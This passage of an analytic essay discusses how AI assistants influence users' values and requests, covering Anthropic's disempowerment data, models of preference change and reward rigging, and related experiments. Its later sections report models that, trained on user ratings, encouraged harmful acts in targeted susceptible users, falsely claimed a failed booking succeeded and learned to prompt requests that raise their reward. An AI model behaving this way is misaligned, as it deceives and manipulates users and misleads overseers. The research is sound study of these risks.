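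The rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but with only four levels this is a lenient test, because a model that rated every mild case as moderate would pass. The filter also excluded about a tenth of the moderate and severe conversations.

Anthropic estimated that severe cases occurred in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 on each measure. Even at the 1 in 2,100 rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 48,000 in which a user systematically handed over moral judgment.

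The cases clustered in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent each of those about health and those about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use.

### Scripts, permission and commands

To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model group similar conversations and summarize each group. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not exact quotations.

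One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages, often over more than fifty exchanges. Claude supplied the wording and emojis and told them when to press send, such as after waiting three or four hours. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one. In other conversations, people asked Claude's permission for everyday decisions, or called it "Master" and asked it to command or punish them. Some users depended on it for almost everything and asked whether to shower or eat first.

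Users who asked Claude to tell them what to do did not all mean the same thing by it. Those who treated Claude as an authority most often treated it as an expert or mentor, as many people treat a doctor. In some of the "Master" conversations, the user was the one who insisted on the title. Others involved creative roleplay, and a person who is only playing at obedience may not have given Claude any control over their choices.

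Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these people. They asked for what Claude gave them and usually accepted it with little argument. Anthropic attributes the problem to users "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude obliging.

### What the requests covered

Suppose a user named Owen has been on two dates with a woman and asks Claude what to text her. Claude writes a message and advises him to wait three hours so that he won't seem too keen. After eighty such messages, Owen might come to think of courtship as a contest. That change would be imposed influence, because he asked only for help with the texts. Repeating the request doesn't extend it to his outlook, and Claude's earlier answers have already influenced him by the time he makes the later requests.

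Users who ask "am I wrong?" come closer to inviting influence on their values. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding knows that a good answer might change how much weight she gives to family, but her question is about one wedding. In many of the relationship conversations, Claude went on to call a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. If the woman had asked only about her own behavior, a similar judgment of her sister's character would go beyond what she invited.

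Sharma and colleagues' deeper objection is that people have to discover their values for themselves. They cite the psychotherapy of Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them. On this view, an assistant that replaces the user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even if it means well and judges wisely.

This standard is demanding, because people have always taken some of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and even Rogers was not neutral with Gloria. It also makes Ruth's coach hard to defend. Anthropic counts it as distortion when people's value judgments move away from those they "actually hold", as when someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative fulfillment he really values. Ruth paid for a shift in roughly the opposite direction, but it still took her away from what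 she had valued for years. To clear her coach, we would have to count her wish to change as one of the values she actually held, and for that we would need to know what she had asked for.

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone need not be disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. The researchers say they don't want to treat such relationships as a disorder. They worry mainly about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

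A novice in a well-run monastery has both. She can read the order's rule before she joins, she goes through a long trial period, and other people can see how her superiors treat her. Owen can leave more easily, since he only has to close a window, but he doesn't know which way Claude's advice about women tends to lean or what a year of taking it does to people. Sharma and colleagues would like standard tests of the values that different models express, so that users would have some idea of what they were choosing. Such tests would help show which way the advice leans, but nobody can yet tell Owen much about the effects of taking it for a year.

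### Ratings and regrets

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares it with Anthropic. The researchers applied the same measures to more than 500,000 such conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three measures, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

In conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. But users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

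In the December sample, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically, someone had sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. The summaries include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The low ratings follow partly from the definition of harm, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one sign of it. The ratings therefore don't establish that people like being directed until they see the results. A user whose script from Claude led to a happy marriage would not appear among the regretful, and neither would anyone whose values changed so smoothly that she had nothing to complain about. Sharma and colleagues found no case in December of a user who had adopted a value judgment that wasn't hers.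 We would expect that result if such changes are very rare, but also if the people who undergo them are content.

As with the addiction researcher, regret is better evidence than approval, but it isn't perfect. People also say "it wasn't me" about a message that went badly, and a user might have been happy to call the same text his own if it had got a warm reply.

### Whether Claude cultivated the requests

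Users who voluntarily let the assistant decide for them may have learned to do so from the assistant. If so, their requests might be induced, like Joan's plea to her chatbot.

The conversations offer some evidence against this. When users' beliefs were at stake, the distortion usually grew as Claude confirmed a suspicion and the user built on it. But when users handed over judgments or actions, most conversations stayed at the same level throughout. These users seem to have arrived wanting direction, and Claude did not usually lead them to want more of it during the conversation.

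But the researchers saw each conversation on its own. A woman who opens with "tell me what to do" may have asked her friends the same thing all her life, or she may have learned from two hundred earlier chats that Claude always has an answer. We can't tell from one transcript whether she sent the message, regretted it the next morning, or also asked her sister.

The rise over time also doesn't show whether the requests were cultivated, because other causes could produce it. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential increased over the year, most sharply around June 2025. This was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took months rather than happening all at once. People also talked to Claude more about personal matters, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in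 Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. And as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to report, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the total.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training encourages Claude to take over. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. This is mildly reassuring, but the preference model didn't discourage taking over either. It also rated one reply at a time, so the test could not detect whether the system would benefit from making a user more likely to ask again next week.

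An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could recruit volunteers for several months and give half of them an assistant that answers "what should I do?" directly, and the other half one that first asks what they are inclined to do. If the people with the direct assistant came to ask for direction more often than the others, and about smaller things, the assistant would have helped to cause their requests. The evidence would be stronger if they also became less able to decide when no assistant was available. Researchers could also count how often people asked for a script just after Claude had offered to write one, since those people were only consenting to an offer.

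In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm from chatbots that act like caring companions usually develops over the course of the relationship rather than in any one reply. Each answer may be warm and sensible while decisions gradually "migrate to the system". They want assistants to watch for warning signs, such as a user delegating important choices, without permanently labeling anyone as vulnerable. This seems right, but an assistant can't see a pattern across months without keeping a record of those months, which some users will not want. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns.

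### What flattery does to people who like it

Experiments on flattering chatbots can supply the comparison group that transcripts lack. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with about 1,600 people in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

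These participants were asking much the same question as the Claude users who wanted to know whether they were wrong. The results suggest that a chatbot could increase such requests without anyone planning it, because a person who asks for a judgment and hears that she did nothing wrong becomes more likely to bring her next quarrel to the same chatbot. However, the experiments measured participants' stated intentions, not whether they later called the friend they had argued with.

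Users may also fail to recognize flattery. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people talk about political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots, and after a short conversation with them held their views more strongly and with more certainty. They regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. If Owen says he relies on Claude because it is neutral, it may seem neutral to him only because it agrees with him.

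The best evidence on dependence comes from a month-long study by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) with about 3,500 participants. They varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users, which is related to flattery but not the same. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people at first but became less appealing over the month, even as signs of attachment and people's intention to seek out AI companionship grew. If someone wants more of a thing while enjoying it less, her continued requests are weak evidence that it is good for her.

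People also act on what chatbots tell them. In an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), British participants spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about three-quarters later reported following its advice. As Sharma and colleagues note, neither this study nor Kirk's found a discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being. This doesn't show that the advice was harmful, but it does mean we can learn little about whether advice helped from people's readiness to follow it.

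### The developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how far their models should let people rely on them. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code usually just wants the code, so Claude should write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said she wants to become a better programmer, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for her. Claude may comfort people who come to it for emotional support, but should also care whether they have other sources of it.

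Under this rule, Claude can simply write Owen's first text. If he has mentioned that he wants to get better at talking to women, it should help him find his own words. If Claude can still see the earlier messages, then by the eightieth it should probably have asked whether he wants to date by having Claude write his texts.

The difficulty is that Claude's prediction could depend on whether it imagines Owen reflecting before the first scripted message or after the eightieth.

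OpenAI's Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists human agency as one of the five, and OpenAI describes it as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that takes instructions too literally or aims at immediate approval. The passage also warns against the opposite failing, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which OpenAI considers a risk of "paternalism or worse".

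The Spec gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz sums up the approach as warning people who are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. Under this approach, the model could tell Owen that the three-hour wait is a bit of a game, then write the message if he still wants it.

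Owen might also tell the model to stop asking what he thinks and just give him instructions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI added its guidance on supporting agency as a default, so Owen could probably switch much of it off by asking. The rules on flattery are stricter. The model may take a particular side if a user explicitly requests it, but should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user would like to hear. That rule would have stopped Joan's chatbot from praising finishing work early, because nobody had asked it to.

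Anthropic and OpenAI would handle many requests alike. They differ most when a user explicitly asks for a kind of dependence that seems bad for her. Anthropic gives Claude more room to act on its own view of her interests, while OpenAI gives more weight to what she has said. OpenAI's approach protects people better from a model that misjudges them, but protects them less if the model's earlier replies helped produce the request. But someone in immediate danger may need to be told exactly what to do, and Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment in such cases.

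Neither set of rules guarantees how the models behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unwanted replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. These figures describe the model's replies, and a user could still become dependent on the model even if every reply passed.

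Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically. The first time Owen wants a full script, an assistant might ask whether he would prefer help working out what he wants to say, and ask again a month later. Owen could then compare his two answers, as Daniel could if his therapist asked him a similar question at the outset. A developer would have to train this habit carefully, because when the researchers had a model grade replies for disempowerment, it sometimes failed a piece of advice but passed the same advice with a phrase such as "but you know best" at the end. An assistant trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase while still making users' decisions for them.

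## A reward model with and without the user's request

Developers who want a system to treat requested influence differently must include the request in the score they train it on. This is hard because a typical score reflects what happened to a person and how somebody rated it, but not whether the person asked for it. The gap is easy to see in Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model, in which the AI can change a person's reward function.

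### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect the highest total score it can. The designer specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace that single function with a set of reward functions, one for each frame of mind the person could be in. An action can then change the person's frame of mind as well as the world, and the same action can get a different score depending on which frame of mind it is judged from.

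The main example is Bob, who starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his original self. The original Bob scores each step with conspiracy content at −100 and each step without it at +10. The conspiracy theorist scores a step with it at +100 and a step without it at −100. The original Bob would not want to see such content even if he had come to enjoy it, and the conspiracy theorist would want to see it even if he had lost interest.

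Bob's beliefs change, and he also comes to want something he used to dislike. Only the second is a change of preference, and the scores measure it.

Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at all five of five steps. The total depends entirely on which Bob does the scoring:

| Who judges | Influence at all five steps | No influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | +50 |
| Whoever Bob is at each step | +300 | +50 |
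| Bob as he is at the end | +500 | +50 |

The middle row comes to +300 because the original Bob scores the first step −100 and the conspiracy theorist scores each of the other four +100. If the AI does nothing, Bob never changes, so all three judges are the same man and agree.

One might object that the middle total depends on arbitrary numbers. If the original Bob hates the idea enough, he could score the first step at −1,000, and five steps of influence would no longer be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to make influence worthwhile again, and so on without end. Adding one self's points to another's only makes sense if both use the same scale, and the model doesn't guarantee that they do. In practice, the scores would come from asking or watching people in each frame of mind, so they would also reflect moods, mistakes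 and false beliefs.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores an AI should maximize. Under one rule, the designer declares which self is the right judge, so the rule works only as well as the designer chooses. The table gives the results of the other seven for Bob and for the would-be poet, who dreams of writing poetry but would dislike a poet's life if the AI talked him into it.

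| What the AI maximizes | Bob | The poet |
|---|---|---|
| The person's scores at each moment | Influence | Do nothing |
| The final self's scores | Influence | Influence, then stop at the last step |
| The initial self's scores | Do nothing | Influence |
| The scores he would have given without the AI | Do nothing | Influence |
| His scores at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence |
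| His scores at each moment, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| A result that every possible self rates at least as high as inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues consider influence undesirable in both cases. Only the last two rules avoid it in both, and they do so by having the AI do nothing.

Under the final self's scores, the AI keeps the poet writing until the last step and then leaves him alone, apparently so that he returns to his old ambition just in time to approve of having been a poet. A system can therefore maximize final approval without permanently changing a person, as long as the version of them that would approve is present when the rating is given.

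Using the initial self's scores protects Bob only if developers learn his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If they learn them afterward, his initial self is the conspiracy theorist, so the AI gets the most reward by keeping him that way. If he happened to recover, it would try to draw him back in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because each time he could ask for more of the same.

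The result can also depend on how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose it maximizes Bob's moment-by-moment scores. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, influence totals 100 and inaction only 30, so it influences him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that such an AI will permanently change a person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score per step would be higher after the change than it could be without it. Any one-time loss from making the change eventually becomes small next to the gains that follow.

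Making the AI short-sighted is not a general solution. Clickbait earns a high score immediately, and the loss of trust comes later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step keeps serving it.

### Why the safe rules recommend doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues define the no-influence baseline as the probability of each possible course the person's preferences could take if the AI did nothing at every step. An AI influences the person if its behavior changes those probabilities. A scoring rule creates an incentive to influence if every way of getting the highest score changes them.

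This definition deliberately includes side effects. By this definition, an AI rewarded purely for behaving randomly would still have an incentive to influence people if its random behavior happened to change them. That is sensible for anyone who wants to know whether a system will change people, but less useful for recognizing an induced request, which depends on what the influencer stands to gain from the request.

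"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for some systems, such as a recommender, which has to recommend something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. If a company could choose its own baseline, it could pick one that made its product look harmless.

In Bob's case, the rule that every self must rate the result at least as high as inaction allows no conspiracy content, though it sounds much more permissive than a ban on influence. The original Bob gives five steps of inaction a total of +50, and replacing any one of them with conspiracy content lowers his total by 110 points, so he vetoes even a single step. The conspiracy theorist would give the five steps of inaction −500, but he can't veto them, because the rule compares every policy with inaction and inaction is always at least as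 good as itself.

Kanwal and Tran criticize the rule on these grounds and expect it to often recommend inaction in real settings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider building the system at all if no helpful action satisfies every self. This is good advice for a machine that shows Bob conspiracy theories, but bad advice for Ruth's coach, whom the rule would also stop.

### The same numbers as a welcome change

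Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores each nudge at −100 and each step of being left alone at +10. Exercise gives her energy, and when she is energized she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

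Diana and Bob have the same numbers and the same available actions, and those actions affect their frames of mind in the same way. Many people would still want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike, so it will get at least one case wrong. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a single AI that starts at random in one situation or the other.

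A designer could handle these two cases by choosing the original Bob and the energetic Diana as the judges. But a chatbot or social network affects people's hobbies, politics and travel plans all at once, and nobody can choose the right judge in advance for every possible change.

An obvious objection is that the model must omit whatever fact lets us tell Bob's case from Diana's, and that the designer could add it. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that designers could collect every relevant fact, especially as scores. Keswani and colleagues face a similar difficulty with people whose moral judgments change between sessions. Developers might want to follow a change that came from careful thought and ignore one that didn't, but they would need to know why the answers changed.

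The nudges are arguably paternalistic as well. Diana never asked for them, so they are imposed influence, however glad she is afterwards. Now suppose that in January, when she had plenty of energy, Diana had signed up for the trainer and asked it to keep nudging her until June, even when she complained. The influence would then be invited, which makes a large difference to whether the trainer has wronged her, but her scores in March could be exactly the same.

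### Scoring the change itself

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model lets a person express a wish to be influenced only indirectly, by giving high scores to actions that happen to influence her. They suggest extending the model so that each self could also score the move from one frame of mind to another.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would help. Suppose the tired Diana still scores each nudge at −100, but gives a one-off +600 to becoming an energetic person. Five nudges would then total +100 by her own standard, compared with +50 for being left alone. The energetic Diana prefers the nudges anyway, so the trainer could nudge her and still satisfy every self. If the original Bob gave −600 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his total for five steps of influence would fall to −1,100, and the two cases would no longer have the same numbers.

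A score of this kind could capture Ruth's wish to care less about promotion. But a person can want to change without asking anyone to change them. Joan might also have liked to care less about her job, and still not have wanted her email software to change her. She could have preferred to talk to her sister, or to wait until she had paid off her mortgage. An AI that acted on such a wish without a request would be relying on predicted consent.

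A designer who wants the user's request itself to affect the AI's score has to record it as an event. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a rule for scoring a whole history, they can turn it into an ordinary fixed-reward problem by storing the history as part of the state. The history can include what the user asked for and when. But an AI whose score depends on a request may be able to affect whether the user makes that request.

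### An assistant that gains from being asked

This example adds a user's request to the model, using invented numbers. An AI assistant can help people care less about their work, and its score depends on whether the user asked it to.

To keep the arithmetic simple, leaving her alone earns 0. If she asked for the influence, the reward model scores each step by her preferences at that step, so five steps of influence earn 300, as in Bob's case. If she did not ask, it uses her earlier preferences and influence would earn −500, so the assistant does better to leave her alone.

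Left to themselves, 10 percent of users ask. If the assistant prompts them, 60 percent ask. Each prompt costs the assistant 10 points, because users find it slightly annoying. The average scores per user are:

- without prompting, 0.1 × 300 = 30
- with prompting, 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170

The assistant therefore prompts every user to make a request. To protect users, the designer made influence depend on a request, but this also made requests valuable to the system.

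Prompting increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a request by more than 10/300, or about 3.3 percentage points, which is far less than it does here. To deter prompting with a penalty alone, the designer would have to recognize every prompt and subtract more than 140 points for each one, in addition to the 10 already subtracted.

Prompts are difficult to recognize because they can take almost any form. A prompt might be an honest announcement that the assistant offers this kind of help, or a string of remarks about how tired Joan sounds. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so training favors whichever produces more requests. The requests don't reveal the difference either, which is one reason it is so hard to tell whether the Claude users who asked for direction had learned to do so from Claude.

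### Counting only requests that would have come anyway

The designer can remove this incentive by changing which requests count. Suppose a request permits influence only if the user would have made it without prompting. Prompting then adds no requests that count, and it still subtracts 10 points. If prompting doesn't put off anyone who would have asked anyway, the assistant earns 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 points when it prompts and 30 when it doesn't.

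This unprompted-request test protects Joan, who would probably not have pleaded for help if her chatbot had never mentioned her tiredness. It also excludes people who deserve the help. Of every 100 users in the illustration, 10 would ask anyway, 50 would ask only if prompted, and 40 would not ask either way. If the assistant prompts them all, the test excludes 50 of the 60 people who ask.

Some of those 50 have talked themselves into something because the assistant kept bringing it up. Others may have wanted this kind of help for years without knowing it existed. If 30 of the 50 belong to the second group, the test excludes changes worth 0.3 × 300 = 90 points per user that people would have requested had they known about the service. Ruth might fail the test if she first got the idea from her coach's leaflet.

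A better comparison might be with a user who had received a plain notice that the service existed, written by someone with nothing to gain from her answer. In the illustration, 40 of every 100 users would then have requests that count: the 10 who would have asked anyway and the 30 who only needed to know. If sending the notice also takes 10 points off the assistant's score, the assistant still gains 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 points by sending it. A more insistent prompt would bring in 60 requests, but only 40 would count, so pressing people would gain the assistant nothing more than informing them.

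Much then depends on the notice. A worn-out accountant who reads "Help with changing your priorities is available" at midnight may take it as a hint, even though it sounds neutral. Its timing and frequency could matter as much as its wording, and the company would want some control over all three.

Neither version of the test is easy to apply to an individual. A developer could withhold prompts from a random group of users and might find that 10 percent ask for help without prompting and 60 percent ask with it. Five out of six requests from prompted users would be due to the prompting, but the developer couldn't tell which ones. The developer could refer all prompted users who ask to an independent service, so that people who wanted help could still get it and the assistant would gain nothing from prompting them. Joan could then get help with her priorities from someone else, who might begin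 by asking what she likes about her job.

### Learning processes that an agent cannot rig

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied the same kind of problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their agents learn what to value while they act, so they can sometimes benefit from steering what they learn. In one example, an algorithm must ask a user for a secret password and is rewarded when the user enters the right one. It therefore has a reason to tell the user the password while officially asking for it. An assistant that suggests what a user should request from it is in much the same position.

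Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behavior can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The process in the illustration is riggable because prompting raises the chance of a request from 10 to 60 percent, and the request determines whose scores count.

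Their proposed remedy is a counterfactual. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone will have written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing the note. The unprompted-request test works the same way, with the user's request in place of the note.

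Their experiments also show why it matters how a system treats someone who has not answered. An agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 points if it should become a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it should become a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The agent can find out which career is correct by asking a parent, and in one version both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent never asks. Without an answer, it treats the two careers as equally likely, so it takes the money and calculates its score as 4.9. Its true score is −0.1. An agent with the counterfactual rule goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

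An AI that influences people could similarly benefit from not asking whether they want to be influenced, if its designers treated silence as a possible yes. In the illustration, silence counts as no, so the assistant gains nothing by not asking. This is a good reason to make inaction the default when the person has said nothing, even though inaction would be a poor rule if applied to every case.

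An agent that cannot change the average can sometimes still manipulate its reward. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding whether it plays white or black. Normally it gets a point if its own side wins, but before the flip it can choose to reverse this, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each color is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

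An assistant could do something similar with requests. Suppose an auditor checks only that the share of users asking for help stays at 10 percent. The assistant could discourage people whose problems are hard to solve and encourage the same number of people who are easy to please. The share would stay the same, but different people would be asking. The auditor would also have to check who asks and what they ask for.

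People need to be able to revise their requests. Diana may injure her knee in March, and Daniel may decide halfway through therapy that he doesn't want to examine his duty to his parents. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. A system that accepts every new instruction can benefit from shaping the instructions. The counterfactual remedy is to accept only what the user would have said without the system, but this may ignore what she learned along the way.

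As a reasonable compromise, the system could apply the counterfactual test to requests for new influence and accept any request to stop without question. It would still have a reason to discourage people from stopping. But if it wrongly obeys a request to stop, the person can usually ask it to start again.

### Limits on how far and how fast a person changes

Kanwal and Tran instead propose a limit on how much an AI may change a person, which does not depend on reading the user's requests correctly. Designers choose a baseline for how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed, and at each step they measure the distance between that path and the one the AI produces. The sum of these distances must stay within a total budget. Each distance must also stay below a cap, which Kanwal and Tran intend as a limit on the speed of change.

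The formulas are stricter in some ways than this description suggests. They cap the person's distance from the baseline at a given moment, not how much that distance has grown since the previous step, so even a change slow enough for anyone to keep up with would eventually reach the cap. To limit speed, designers would have to compare each step with the one before it.

A change also uses more of the total budget the longer it lasts. If coaching moves Ruth one unit away from her old path and she stays there, she uses one unit of the budget every month afterward. Over a long enough period, any lasting change will exceed any fixed budget. Such a budget would suit an app that should not change its users permanently, but Ruth hired a coach because she wanted the change to last.

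In another way the formulas are too lenient. They compare average preferences, so an AI that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged. A large change would then be certain, but it would not count against the limit.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify a single baseline. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing the student's development with what a human tutor would have produced. They also note that comparing with no intervention can be wrong when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. But their formulas contain no term for whether the person asked, so the formulas would give the same result for Ruth and Joan.

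Giving a larger budget to people who ask would be easy, but it would give the system the same reason to seek requests, even if users set the budget themselves. Setting it would make a user's invitation more precise, because people often say what they want to change without saying how much. In the illustration, prompting adds 50 requests for every 100 users, so the system gains as long as each requested change is worth more than 20 points. To remove the incentive, the budget would have to cut that value from 300 to below 20, which would make the service of little use to the people who wanted it.

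Limits on the size of changes are still worth having for uninvited influence. They would reduce the damage when a system misreads a request, and they work even if nobody has noticed that the system is prompting people. But an AI can't use a size limit to determine which changes a person would welcome.

### What models learn from users' ratings

In all these examples, someone calculates the best policy and assumes that an AI would find it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models find such policies in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, trained it on the users' approval or disapproval, and repeated the process several times.

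Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they badly wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, the model learned to encourage them. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. The second result is closer to a change of preference, but it depended on the unrealistic assumption that users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and therefore rated the rest of the conversation highly.

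Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy clients susceptible, meaning that those clients rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were 2 percent of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement and to give everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible clients from background details about their personalities, and could do so even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

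In another set of conversations, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but began to talk users out of their plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A system that can induce people to withdraw requests it cannot fulfil might also learn to induce requests that would increase its reward.

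Other safeguards worked badly too. Adding standard safety examples made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. They did improve the model's results on general tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it usually justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer checking that reasoning for an intention to manipulate would often have found apparent concern instead.

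No real people took part in these experiments, partly because exposing them to such a system would have been unethical. The models were small even in 2024, although the problem also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations used in the main results lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten, but training became unstable and the behavior did not get much worse. A model can't learn a strategy that takes longer than the conversations it trains on, so we can learn little from these experiments about whether one would learn to make remarks all spring until Joan asked for help.

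Later work gives more reason to take the risk seriously. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites OpenAI's disclosures that year as evidence that learning from user feedback can teach models to flatter people. It also shows that a few malicious users can use their ratings to plant false information in a model, which then repeats it to everyone else. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, susceptible users mainly affected how the model treated people like themselves. Both problems can arise from a small share of the ratings.

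*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants' decisions had real stakes. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behavior changed. Measuring the two separately would also be useful for studying induced requests, because how often an assistant hints may not predict how often it persuades.

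Targeting would make induced requests much harder to detect. Suppose that in the illustration prompting works on only 2 percent of users, and the assistant has learned who they are. If prompting only those users raises the share of them who ask from 10 to 60 percent, the overall request rate rises from 10 to 11 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need to compare about 15,000 users who had the assistant with about 15,000 who had a version that never prompts.

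Williams and colleagues could see the targeting in their own model far more easily, by giving it two users who differed only in a few character traits. A developer could run the same comparison with simulated users and count how often the assistant hints that each should ask for help. This works only if the developer varies the right traits, and the assistant may have learned to respond to one the developer didn't think of.

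## Predicting the consent a person never gave

A developer who can't tell which users would have asked for help unprompted could train a model to guess. If the guesses were good enough, the assistant might be able to act on predicted consent without a request. Doctors have relied on something similar for decades for the many patients who can't say what they want.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Doctors save her life, but she has severe brain damage, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

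In many countries, S's family would have to make a "substituted judgment", which means choosing what she would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have decided, which is the only part software can help with, from the ethical claim that others should therefore follow that decision.

### From a national survey to a model of one patient

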